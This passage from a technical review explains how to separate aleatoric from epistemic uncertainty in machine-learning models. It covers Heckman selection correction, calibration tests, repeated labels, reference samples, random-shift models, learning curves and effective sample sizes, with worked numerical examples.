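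Howe compared the usual methods with one that the economist James Heckman introduced in 1979. Heckman's method fits one equation for the outcome and another for whether a case gets recorded, and estimates the correlation between their errors. It works best with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a case is recorded but not its outcome, such as which site happened to collect the data.

The table shows results for the regions where cases were least likely to be recorded, when the correlation between the hidden factor and the noise was 0.9. Each method's intervals were meant to contain 90% of new outcomes. Bias is measured in the units of the outcome, whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

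| Method | Instrument available? | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble, reweighted with the exact chances of selection | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman correction, fitted in two steps | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman correction, fitted in two steps | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman correction, fitted jointly | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

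The ensemble's members all converge on the same wrong average, so their disagreement can't reveal the error. When Howe set the correlation to zero, the ensemble's intervals were accurate in the same sparse regions, so the scarcity of records doesn't explain the error.

Reweighting made things worse, even though Howe supplied the exact chances of selection, which nobody would have in practice. Cases selected despite a low chance of selection tend to have an unusually favourable hidden factor, and therefore unusual noise. Reweighting gives these cases the most influence.

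The last row shows that intervals can have good coverage even when the average prediction is badly wrong. Without an instrument, the jointly fitted networks disagreed so widely that their intervals contained most outcomes.

The correction succeeds because it uses the inputs and the instrument for the cases that were left out, as well as the recorded outcomes. It also assumes that the two errors are jointly normal, which Howe's simulation guaranteed. The correction did less well on real house prices and wine ratings, where Howe imposed the selection but the noise was real. Its calibration error in the under-recorded regions was 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine, compared with 0.201 and 0.223 for an ensemble. Networks trained on all the data before selection had errors of 0.026 and 0.049.

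### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, revised in 2026, argue that the usual estimates miss much of what "epistemic" should cover. Waegeman also co-wrote the 2019 introduction that sets out the standard view. The paper separates five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best model in the chosen family.
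- Estimation bias is the gap between that best model and the average of the models that training actually produces. It comes from limited data and from regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit noise.
- Data uncertainty is the variation that would come from training on a different random sample.
- Procedural uncertainty is the variation that comes from the training process, such as the random starting weights.
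- Distributional uncertainty comes from differences between the training and test data, as in Malinin and Gales.

The first two are kinds of bias and the next two are kinds of variance. Adding the noise in the outcomes to the earlier formula for mean squared error gives the expected error of a prediction:

expected squared error = noise variance + squared bias + variance of the predictions

Jiménez and colleagues use a general version of the bias-variance decomposition that holds for any proper scoring rule. The noise variance is the true aleatoric uncertainty, and the bias and variance terms are epistemic. But an ensemble estimates the epistemic part only from the variance of its members' predictions, which leaves out the bias.

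The bias turns up in the aleatoric estimate instead. A network like Kendall and Gal's learns its noise variance from the squared gaps between its predictions and the outcomes. Those gaps include the network's own systematic error, so:

predicted noise variance ≈ true noise variance + squared bias

If a network's predictions are 0.3 too low in a region where the true noise variance is 0.01, it will learn a variance of 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.10. A user would conclude that the noise variance there is ten times what it is, and would have no reason to collect more records.

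Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a regression that has one input between 0 and 1. On the left, the true curve oscillates rapidly and there is almost no noise, so the only difficulty is learning the curve. On the right, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. They trained an ensemble of ten networks, which smoothed over the oscillations on the left. The ensemble's estimated aleatoric uncertainty was high there, even though the true noise was close to zero, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, even though its predictions were clearly wrong.

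With 100 training records, the ensemble's predictions were off by an average of 0.147 over the whole range, while its epistemic variance averaged 0.007, a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 500 records, the average deviation fell to 0.100 and the epistemic variance to 0.004, but the ensemble's aleatoric estimate on the left was still too high.

This failure differs from the one in Howe's simulation. There, the smoothed curve misses points in the training data, so the error still appears in the estimated uncertainty, even if as the wrong type. A model trained on selectively recorded outcomes can fit all its data well and still be wrong about the target population. In data set C, even the estimated aleatoric variance was too low. Jiménez and colleagues list distributional uncertainty among the five sources, but their experiments are about the other four.

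### The variation that one data set cannot show

Their second argument is that ensembles miss part of the variance too. To measure all of it, they used a reference distribution, as the 2024 study of evidential methods had done. They drew 20 separate data sets from the known process and trained 10 networks with different random starting weights on each, which made 200 networks in all. For any input, the law of total variance splits the variance of the 200 predictions:

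total variance = average variance within each data set + variance of the data sets' averages

The first part is procedural uncertainty and the second is data uncertainty. A standard ensemble trains all its members on the same data set, so it can estimate only procedural uncertainty. If that data set has no points near one of the peaks, all ten members will miss the peak, and their agreement will make the wrong prediction look reliable.

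With 100 records, the reference variance averaged 0.041, about six times the ensemble's 0.007. The ensemble's failure to capture data uncertainty probably can't explain the whole gap. Jiménez and colleagues found that procedural uncertainty was the larger part of the total at almost every point, so an ensemble that measured it fully should have reached more than half of the total. Training each member on a random 60% of the records didn't help, and gave a variance of 0.006.

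They repeated the exercise with 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. Since they couldn't draw fresh data from the city, they split the trips into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The variance estimate from an ensemble trained on 1% of the trips was 0.0083, about 64% of the reference variance.

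Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that ensembles capture only the training randomness but consider this limitation less serious. They resampled each training set repeatedly, trained an ensemble on each version, and split the resulting mutual information in the same way. The table shows the size of the part that ensembles miss relative to the part they capture.

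| Training data | Examples | Missed part relative to captured part | Missed share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 23% |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 40% |

Jain and Bates conclude that people who want less uncertain predictions may do better to train a larger ensemble than to collect more data. That is reasonable for the larger data sets, but the missing share seems too large to ignore for the 900 skin images, where it is largest. Of the four data sets, the skin images are the closest to a small group's records.

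Even a perfect measure of variance would not reveal selection bias. If someone drew 20 new data sets by the process that produced C, the resulting estimates would agree closely, but none would be likely to come near the true rate. Resampling the existing records has the same limitation. Jiménez and colleagues could measure bias in their regression only because they had defined the true curve themselves.

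They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical work and checking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data can show that a model has smoothed over a curve, but records held out of C lack the same cases as the rest of C. The check needs data from the target population, and *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) uses a limited amount of such data to bound how badly a medical model could perform on that population.

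### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that epistemic estimates can still be trustworthy in a narrower, testable sense. An ordinary model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance of yes turn out to be yes. Hoarau extends this to second-order distributions. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among the cases for which it reports the same distribution, the share of yes outcomes equals that distribution's mean.

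Hoarau proves that in such a model, the spread of the distribution gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives, so the spread can't encode the model's bias. Hoarau calls this an impossibility theorem and presents it as complementary to the argument by Jiménez and colleagues that bias prevents anyone from estimating all of the epistemic uncertainty. But Hoarau holds that a model can be trusted locally if it passes the test.

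The two papers compare predictions with different rates. Suppose 40% of people carry the blood marker from the earlier example, and a model predicts 30% for everyone even though the records show who the carriers are. By Jiménez and colleagues' definition, the model is biased by 30 points for carriers, whose true rate of illness is 60%, and by 20 points for everyone else, whose rate is 10%. By Hoarau's definition, it is calibrated, because 30% of the people given that prediction are ill.

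The test relies on an equivalent condition. Let m and V be the mean and variance of the reported distribution, and let r be the actual share of yes outcomes among the cases that receive it. The average squared distance between r and the probabilities drawn from the distribution is:

average squared distance = (r − m)² + V

A calibrated model has r = m, so the distance equals V, the epistemic uncertainty it reported. Suppose a model reports a mean of 30% and a variance of 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 points) for a set of cases. If 40% of those cases are yes, the distance is 0.0125, and subtracting the variance gives an error of 0.01. To apply this to an ensemble, Hoarau groups test cases for which the members gave similar predictions, calculates the difference in each group and averages the results.

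On CIFAR-10, which Hoarau turned into ten yes-or-no tasks, ensembles and dropout had errors of about 0.01 or less, while random forests, which average many decision trees, had about 0.04. Some of the forests' error may come from the test averaging each tree's predictions over a group of cases before measuring how much the trees differ, which hides disagreements that vary from case to case. Hoarau proves that this problem disappears with unlimited data and ever smaller groups, but the number of groups needed can grow exponentially with the number of ensemble members.

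A more basic difficulty is that the reported variance, V, cancels out. The test subtracts V from a distance that already includes it, leaving only the squared error of the mean. If 30% of people are ill, a model that gives everyone a 30% risk with no spread would pass, and so would one that treats every rate from 0 to 60% as equally plausible for everyone, with a variance of 0.03. The test therefore can't show whether a model has reported too much epistemic uncertainty or too little, although its name suggests that it can.

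It also requires labelled test cases from the same distribution as the cases where the model will be used. In the second population of 10,000, a model that predicts 60% for everyone would pass when tested on any random part of the investigator's 1,000 records, but its predictions would be 18 points too high for the whole population.

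## What extra measurements make separation possible

The calibration test that Hoarau proposed can't check the amount of epistemic uncertainty a model reports, partly because it uses only one label for each case. A second label for the same case makes that check possible. Among other measurements, a small random sample can reveal bias, records from several sites can show how much populations tend to differ, and retraining on more and fewer records can show how much of a group's error comes from a shortage of data.

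### Two labels for the same case

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance for each of 1,000 scans. Every scan may be so ambiguous that any doctor is as likely to say yes as no, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model giving both kinds the same prediction. If one doctor labels each scan, about 500 labels will be yes in either case.

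Now suppose two doctors label each scan independently. The last column adds an intermediate case, in which doctors say yes 80% of the time for half of the scans and 20% of the time for the other half.

| | Every scan ambiguous | Half clearly yes, half clearly no | Half at 80%, half at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors say yes | 25% | 50% | 34% |
| They disagree | 50% | 0% | 32% |
| Both say no | 25% | 50% | 34% |
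| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

If a scan has a chance p of getting a yes, two independent labels are both yes with probability p². The average of p² over the scans is m² + V, where m is the average of p and V is its variance, so:

epistemic variance = share of cases with two yes labels − (share of yes labels)²

The aleatoric variance, the average of p(1 − p), is half the rate of disagreement, so an investigator can calculate both parts of the variance by counting, without a prior or an ensemble.

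Repeated labels would also help the investigator with data set B, who needed to know that the process had flipped 20% of the labels. If she runs the process twice on each person, the two labels disagree whenever it flips exactly one of them, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Solving for the flip rate gives 20% or 80%, and she can choose 20% if she knows that the process is right more often than not. She can then correct the 38% to 30%. This assumes that the process flips yes and no labels equally often. Otherwise she has three unknowns (the disease rate and two error rates) but only two observed shares, so she needs a third label per person.

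The calculation also requires the two sets of errors to be independent. If both labels come from the same mistaken medical record, they will agree and appear correct. In occupation coding, a second coder from the same institute would share some of the first coder's habits, so comparing their labels would miss some of the errors.

A disagreement rate of 32% could come from careless labelling of clear cases or from careful labelling of ambiguous ones. To find out whether better labelling would help, an investigator needs to know the right answers for at least some of the cases.

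### Higher-order calibration and its cost in labels

Ahdritz and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee for models that predict second-order distributions. They group the cases that receive the same prediction and look at how the true label probabilities vary within each group. A model is higher-order calibrated if its second-order distribution matches that variation. It should put all its weight on 50% for the 1,000 ambiguous scans, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the clear ones.

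They prove that, whatever process generates the labels, the aleatoric estimate of such a model equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in a group of cases that the model treats alike. The epistemic estimate equals the actual spread of the label probabilities within that group. A large epistemic estimate therefore means that the model is treating different cases alike. It doesn't show whether the cause is too few training records, too simple a model, or an unrecorded feature that distinguishes the cases.

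Matching the whole second-order distribution takes many labels per case. For yes-or-no questions, if a model exactly predicts the results of k labels per case, its second-order distribution is off by at most 50/√k percentage points on average, or 5 points with 100 labels. Two labels per case are enough for the aleatoric variance, because it depends only on the average and the spread of the probabilities. Entropy isn't a polynomial in the probabilities, and the guarantee for it requires more labels per case for greater accuracy.

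The number of cases matters too. By their formula, about 1,000 cases in each group, with two labels per case and two possible labels, are enough to estimate the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1 on their scale of distance, with 95% confidence. With ten possible labels, the figure is about 8,200. These are worst-case guarantees. About 400 pairs are enough to estimate just the rate of disagreement on a yes-or-no question to within 5 percentage points.

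Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. They first trained a network on 45,000 other images with one label each, then adjusted its predictions using repeated labels for half of the CIFAR-10H images. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people recognised easily, while those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures.

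They acknowledge that the method can't be used for outcomes that happen only once. In the blood marker example, a model that predicts the same 30% risk for carriers and non-carriers has a true epistemic variance of 0.06. Estimating that variance from repeated outcomes would require each person to live through the same risk twice. Testing everyone twice for the disease would reveal only the test's errors. They leave open whether a fixed budget is better spent on more labels per case or on more cases.

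### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, had already studied the two-label case. They train a model on pairs of labels, so that it predicts a first label and then a second label given the first. For the intermediate scans in the table, the model should give the first label a 50% chance of being yes. Given that the first is yes, the scan is more likely to be one of the 80% ones, and the chance that the second is yes rises to 68%. The epistemic variance is:

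chance of yes × (chance of a second yes after a first yes − chance of yes) = 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09

Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who looks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs of answers to the same question exactly when it gives the right mean and variance of the true probability for each group of cases it treats alike. The variance also gives an interval for the true probability, but the interval is wide. If the epistemic standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the 95% interval extends 22 points either side of the predicted probability.

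Their most useful result for checking a model doesn't require it to be calibrated. Take any prediction q for a case whose true chance of yes is p, and code each label as 1 or 0. Because the two labels are independent:

average of (first label − q) × (second label − q) = (p − q)²

When each case has two independent labels, the product (label₁ − q)(label₂ − q), where q is the model's predicted probability, averages to the model's squared error against the true probability. For example, if the model predicts 30% and the true chance is 60%, the product averages 0.09. This squared error includes the bias that an ensemble misses when all its members make the same mistake. With one label per case, the average of (label − q)² also includes the noise in the label.

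But each product is a noisy measurement. When the chance is near 50%, the product is about 0.25 or −0.25, so detecting a typical error of 10 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 2,500 pairs. Johnson and colleagues used a million pairs for an illustration with intervals for individual inputs.

They compared the method with others on CIFAR-10H. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table shows each method's predicted epistemic variance and its actual squared error against the shares of human labels, summed over the classes. The two should be equal.

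| Method | Predicted, ordinary images | Actual, ordinary images | Predicted, harder images | Actual, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

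The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder images while its epistemic estimate stayed the same. Pair prediction tracked the change, and it was about as accurate as the ensemble and other standard networks on the ordinary images. This result is better evidence than the correlations in the disentanglement benchmarks, because with 50 labels per image we can directly measure the quantity the methods estimate.

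Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. They compared each statement's probability before and after the model had seen it, which identified false statements better than the usual filters did. The resulting confidence score should never exceed 1, but it was about 10,000 for some malformed statements. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to numerical outcomes and proves that a model trained on single outcomes can estimate only the total uncertainty.

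A cheaper option is to use repeated labels only to check an ordinary model. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks to recognise facial expressions and compared their uncertainty estimates with the votes of ten people per face. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, but the epistemic estimate's correlation was nearly as high, at 0.59. The epistemic estimate was therefore far from a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty, which would have been hard to establish with one vote per face. They still found the split useful, because using both estimates let them reject corrupted images while keeping about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a single score did.

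### A small random sample as a reference

Repeated labels give no information about people missing from the data. To learn about them, an investigator needs a reference sample, a small random sample of the target population with outcomes she trusts. Take the second population of 10,000 from the earlier example, where 60% of the 1,000 recorded people said yes but the true rate is 42%. If she interviews 100 people at random, she should get about 42%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. The 18-point gap between the two samples has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so she can be confident that the large sample is biased.

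Correcting the bias is less useful than finding it. If she subtracts the estimated bias of 18 points from 60%, she gets 42%, which is the reference sample's own estimate with the same standard error, so the thousand records have added nothing to it.

To show a bias b at two standard errors, the reference sample needs about 4σ²/b² people, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. A large sample with that bias has an effective sample size of about σ²/b², so a reference sample big enough to show the bias has about four times the effective sample size for estimating the same rate. For a rate near 50%, it takes about 100 people to show a bias of 10 points, 400 for 5 points and 10,000 for 1 point. At these sizes, the gap has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. An 80% chance takes about twice as many people.

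The large sample becomes useful again for questions that the reference sample is too small to answer. Suppose the population lives in 20 districts. The reference sample has about five people in each, so the standard error of a district's rate is about 22 points. The large sample has 50 people in each. If she subtracts the overall bias of 18 points from each district's figure, the standard error is about 9 points. This works only if the bias is about the same in every district, and five reference people per district are too few to check that.

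She could also combine the two samples if she knew how large such biases usually are. Suppose similar surveys have typically been off by 5 points in either direction. The large sample is then worth about 89 random records, and the best weighted average of the two samples gives it 47% of the weight. That average has a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the reference sample alone. But in this population the bias is 18 points, so the combined estimate would be about 8.5 points too high on average, and she would have done better with the reference sample alone.

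A reference sample also has to be representative and accurately measured, but people refuse interviews and give wrong answers. Using the Axios-Ipsos panel as the reference for the Facebook vaccine survey in May 2021 would have given a bias of about 13 points instead of 17, because the panel's own estimate was too high.

To find out why the data are wrong, an investigator needs one more measurement, such as an expert recheck of some of the records. Suppose a large data set gives a disease rate of 25%, and a reference sample with careful diagnoses gives 30%. Experts then recheck a random selection of the large data set's records and find a rate of 18%. Labeling errors had added 7 points and selection had removed 12. These errors partly cancel, so the total error of 5 points is smaller than either one. Correcting only the labels would make the estimate worse, moving it from 25% to 18%.

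### Several sites and the random-shift model

The size of a typical bias has to come from somewhere, and one source is the differences between data sets. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, model these differences as random. They divide all possible cases into m equally likely cells, where a cell might contain older patients with mild symptoms and good outcomes. Each cell gets a random positive weight, which makes its cases slightly more or less common in the data than in the target population. The investigator then draws n records from this altered population. The average of any quantity with variance σ² has the following variance:

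variance of the average ≈ σ² × (1/n + v/m)

Here v is the variance of the cell weights divided by the square of their mean. Adding records shrinks 1/n but not the shift term, v/m. If the shift term is 0.0025, the effective sample size is 80 for 100 records, 286 for 1,000 and 398 for 100,000, approaching a limit of 400. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's proof covers the case where both terms are of similar size and shrink together. They believe the method is also useful when the shift stays fixed, but haven't proved it.

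The shift term is the same for every quantity, so an investigator can estimate it from quantities she can check. Suppose she has 10,000 records and knows the true population averages of 20 characteristics, such as age and income. For each characteristic, she measures the gap between the records' average and the population average in standard deviations, then squares it. If the squared gaps average 0.0026, subtracting 1/n, or 0.0001, leaves a shift term of 0.0025. The effective sample size for any other average, including the disease rate, is 1/0.0026, or about 385. With only 20 characteristics, the estimate could easily be off by a third, and more if the characteristics are strongly correlated. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's own method needs no population figures. It estimates the shift from the disagreement among several analyses that should all give the same answer in the target population.

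This is consistent with Hennig's proof that data from a single clinic can't reveal an error that all the records share, because the model adds an assumption. It treats all directions of change alike, so the disease rate moves about as much, relative to its standard deviation, as age or income does. Data set C violates this assumption because its other characteristics would match the population, apart from any related to the disease, so the investigator would calculate an effective sample size near 1,000 instead of 14. The 2016 polls are a mixed case, since their errors looked random for Clinton but not for Trump.

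The best evidence on whether real shifts look random comes from projects that repeat the same studies at many sites. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 such studies (650, by a later citation) from 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. Reweighting each site's participants to match another site's recorded characteristics left intervals that were too narrow, so the sites differed in ways the characteristics didn't capture. But on a standard scale, the shift in outcomes among people with similar characteristics was usually no larger than the shift in the characteristics themselves. An analyst could then use the observed shift in characteristics to set a limit on the unobserved shift in outcomes.

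That supports the model for studies that many teams run in the same way, where small accidents of recruitment probably account for much of the variation. It provides little evidence about hospital or workplace records, where illness may affect who is included. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses a diagnostic that would help to distinguish the two situations. Under the random-shift model, the gaps between two data sets, divided by their usual standard errors, should follow a bell curve wider than the standard normal curve. A few gaps far outside that wider curve would suggest selection on those characteristics.

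In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) allow for both systematic and random shift. If a hospital specialises in older patients, they treat the difference in age as systematic and correct it by reweighting. They treat the remaining differences as random and reduce them by pooling data sets. They prove that when the shift is entirely random, pooling does at least as well as weighting one sample to match the other exactly, because exact matching fits the weights to accidental differences. On three multi-site data sets with known target outcomes, their estimates had smaller errors than those of the usual weighting methods.

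Random shifts also affect how complex a model should be. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) shows that random changes in how outcomes depend on inputs act like extra variance and lower the effective sample size. An analyst who tunes a model for the actual number of records will therefore choose one that is too flexible.

### Ranking sources before collecting outcomes

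Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, use the random-shift model to decide which source to collect from next. Their data usefulness coefficient is the share of a model's excess error that adding a source would remove. Excess error here means the error beyond that of the best model of the same kind. If the investigator already has a sample from the target population, the coefficient reduces to:

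usefulness = w/(n + w), where w = 1/(1/k + shift term)

Here n is the size of her current sample, k is the number of new records and w is the number of target records they are worth. Without shift, w equals k and the usefulness is k/(n + k). The table assumes she has 100 target records.

| New source | Records | Shift term | Worth in target records | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 300 | 0 | 300 | 75% |
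| Similar population | 1,000 | 0.002 | 333 | 77% |
| Less similar population | 1,000 | 0.01 | 91 | 48% |
| Less similar population | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 50% |

A million records from the less similar population remove less error than 300 from the target. The investigator can calculate this without outcome data, because she can estimate the shift terms from summary figures for characteristics that all the sources record. This is the method's main advantage, since outcomes are often the expensive part of data collection.

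The coefficient also depends on the data she already has. In its general form, it is the squared correlation between two differences (target minus current data, and new data minus current data), after allowing for any other sources. Zhang and Rothenhäusler give the example of a team that has data from nursing homes and wants to predict outcomes in children's hospitals. Records from all hospitals would be very useful, because they differ from the nursing home data in roughly the same direction as the children's hospitals do. A large new source that repeats the information in the existing data would have a usefulness of about zero.

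One simulation compared a cheap, shifted source with a better one that cost four times as much per record. The cheap source gave lower error at first but soon stopped improving. Once the samples were large enough, a mixture chosen using the random-shift model beat either source alone. The simulated shifts were generated from that same model, so the result tests the calculation but not the assumption that real shifts follow the model.

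There is some evidence against judging sources by their recorded characteristics alone. *CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Bansak and colleagues, 2025) pooled small data sets from many locations, such as the places where a government settles refugees, and grouped the locations by the errors a shared model made in each. This method requires outcomes, but it recovered the true groups better than general measures of distance between data sets did. Rothenhäusler also co-authored that paper. The two results are consistent if the coefficient is used to choose sources before outcomes exist and errors are a better guide afterwards.

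### Learning curves for each group

An investigator who can't get new labels or new sites can still vary the amount of data she uses. A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, drew separate curves for different groups of people to find out why a model makes more mistakes for one group than for another. They split each group's average error as follows:

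error = noise + bias + variance

This is the bias-variance decomposition applied to one group at a time. For yes-or-no predictions, variance lowers the error in cases where the model's typical prediction is wrong, because a deviation from it is then an improvement. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More records reduce the variance, a more flexible model reduces the bias, and only new features reduce the noise.

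To separate the part that more records would remove, Chen and colleagues fit a curve of the form:

error with n records = a × n^(−b) + c

The first term is the error from having too little data, and it shrinks as n grows. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it combines noise with any remaining bias.

They applied this to census data on 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners by 40%. With nearly all the data, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 points, and the curve predicted a gap of about 4 points with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classed 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women as high earners, a gap of 8 points that the curve predicted would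 remain with unlimited data. So more records of the same kind would narrow the first gap somewhat and leave the second unchanged.

For book reviews, by contrast, Chen and colleagues' results suggested that collecting more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender could eliminate the gap. When models predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, some gaps between ethnic groups shrank with more data. Error rates for patients with cancer still ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, and Chen and colleagues suggest looking for missing features or collecting more records for such patients.

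The constant c, the error at which the learning curve levels off, is hard to estimate. Suppose a group's error is 20% with 1,000 records and 15% with 4,000. The curve levels off at 10% if the exponent b is 0.5, but at about 3% if b is 0.25. With 16,000 records, the two curves predict errors of 12.5% and 11.5%, so the investigator would need several thousand test cases from that group to tell them apart. Small groups, for which the question is most pressing, seldom have that many.

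Splitting c into noise and bias is harder still. Chen and colleagues tried several methods to bound the noise in the census data. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares people with similar features, put the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method, based on the statistical distance between high and low earners, gave 0.1% to 4.0% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The two ranges for men don't overlap, so at least one is wrong. Repeated labels would resolve the disagreement for data such as X-ray readings, but a person's income in a given year has only one value.

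*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) applies the same split to discrimination by models that learn partly from unlabelled records, and *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies it to fairness in image classifiers. A learning curve takes many more training runs than the uncertainty scores that Kuzucu and colleagues average over each group, but it measures how additional records change the error.

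A learning curve measures error on held-out records, which share the defects of the training records. In data set C, the estimate would settle quickly at 17.6%, and the curve would show that the investigator had plenty of data. In B, the flipped labels would raise the constant c, and the curve could not distinguish them from real unpredictability.

### Predicting the error directly

*DEUP* (Lahlou et al., 2021) also starts from held-out errors, but it estimates epistemic uncertainty for each case instead of an average for each group. It trains a second model to predict the size of the main model's error on a new case, using errors on cases outside the main model's training set. It then subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty and treats the remainder as epistemic.

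In the earlier example, the network's predictions were 0.3 too low in a region with a noise variance of 0.01. A model trained on held-out errors would predict a squared error of about 0.10 there. If the investigator knows the noise variance, subtracting it leaves 0.09, the square of the network's 0.3 error.

The method therefore includes bias, which ensembles leave out, but it can't supply the 0.01. Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations. In the first, the outcome has no noise, so the whole predicted error is epistemic. In the second, an estimate of the noise is available, for instance from two outcomes for the same case, since half the average squared difference between them equals the noise variance. In the third, neither holds, and they use the total predicted error, which is adequate for ranking cases when the noise is about the same everywhere. But under this ranking, a group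 with noisier labels would appear to have the most epistemic uncertainty, and an investigator who followed it would collect more of the same noisy records.

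## Whether one effective sample size can describe a group

An investigator who has looked closely at a group's records often knows of several faults in them, and a single effective sample size would let her combine their effects in one number. Suppose she has 1,000 records from a group with a 30% disease rate. As in the earlier survey example, 800 come from city people, who make up only 40% of the group, so she gives each country record six times the weight of a city record. She knows from repeated labeling that a faulty process flipped 20% of the labels. The people in the records also differ at random from the target population, enough to make the shift term in the random-shift model 1/400.

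| Step | Calculation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Records | – | 1,000 |
| Unequal weights (Kish's formula) | 1,000 ÷ 2 | 500 |
| Flipped labels, corrected | 500 × 0.32 | 160 |
| Random shift | 1 ÷ (1/160 + 1/400) | 114 |

The weights double the sampling variance and the flips multiply it by about 3.1, so she can apply the two discounts one after the other. The shift contributes a separate variance, which she adds to the sampling variance. The sampling error is about 3.6 percentage points and the typical error from the shift is 2.3. These errors are independent, so their squares add, and the combined error is 4.3 points.

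With 10,000 records of the same kind, the effective sample size would be about 320, and with 100,000 it would be about 390. Adding more records would never raise it above 400.

### When the faults are related

Multiplying the discounts assumes that the flips are unrelated to the weights. Kish's formula treats every record as equally noisy, but a wrong label on a heavily weighted record distorts the estimate more. The table compares three cases where the flip rate averages 20% over the 1,000 records. The disease rate is 30% in both places, and the investigator knows each place's flip rate and corrects for it.

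| Flip rate, city records | Flip rate, country records | After weights and flips | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 160 | 114 |
| 15% | 40% | 19 | 18 |
| 25% | 0% | 368 | 192 |

An investigator who knew only the 20% average would report 114 in all three cases. Her estimate of the disease rate would also be wrong in two of them, at about 37% when the country labels are worse and 23% when they are perfect.

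Adding 1/400 for the shift also assumes that this figure describes how far weighted averages move. If it describes plain averages instead, the shift term for her weighted average is 2/400, because a weighted average is a plain average of each person's value times their weight, and with these weights that product has about twice the variance of the value itself. The effective sample size is then 89 instead of 114, and the ceiling is 200.

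The random-shift model itself may also be wrong. Selection like that in data set C would keep the effective sample size below 14.

### The same records for three questions

Even if all these assumptions hold, 114 is the effective sample size for only one question. Suppose half the group are men, with a disease rate of 35%, and half are women, with a rate of 25%. The investigator might want to estimate the difference between these rates, or she might use the records to check a diagnostic model that is wrong for 10% of people. The table gives the number of clean random records that would let her answer each question as well as she can with the records she has.

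| Estimand | Flips corrected | Flips ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Disease rate | 114 | 30 |
| Gap between men and women | 114 | 196 |
| Diagnostic model's error rate | 70 | 3 |

With 1,000 records, correcting the flips makes the estimate of the disease rate much better but the estimate of the gap worse. The flips bias the overall rate by 8 points, but most of that bias cancels out of the gap, which shrinks from 10 points to 6. Correcting removes this 4-point bias but increases the chance error by two-thirds. With 100,000 records, correcting improves the gap estimate too, giving an effective sample size of 390 against 351 without correction.

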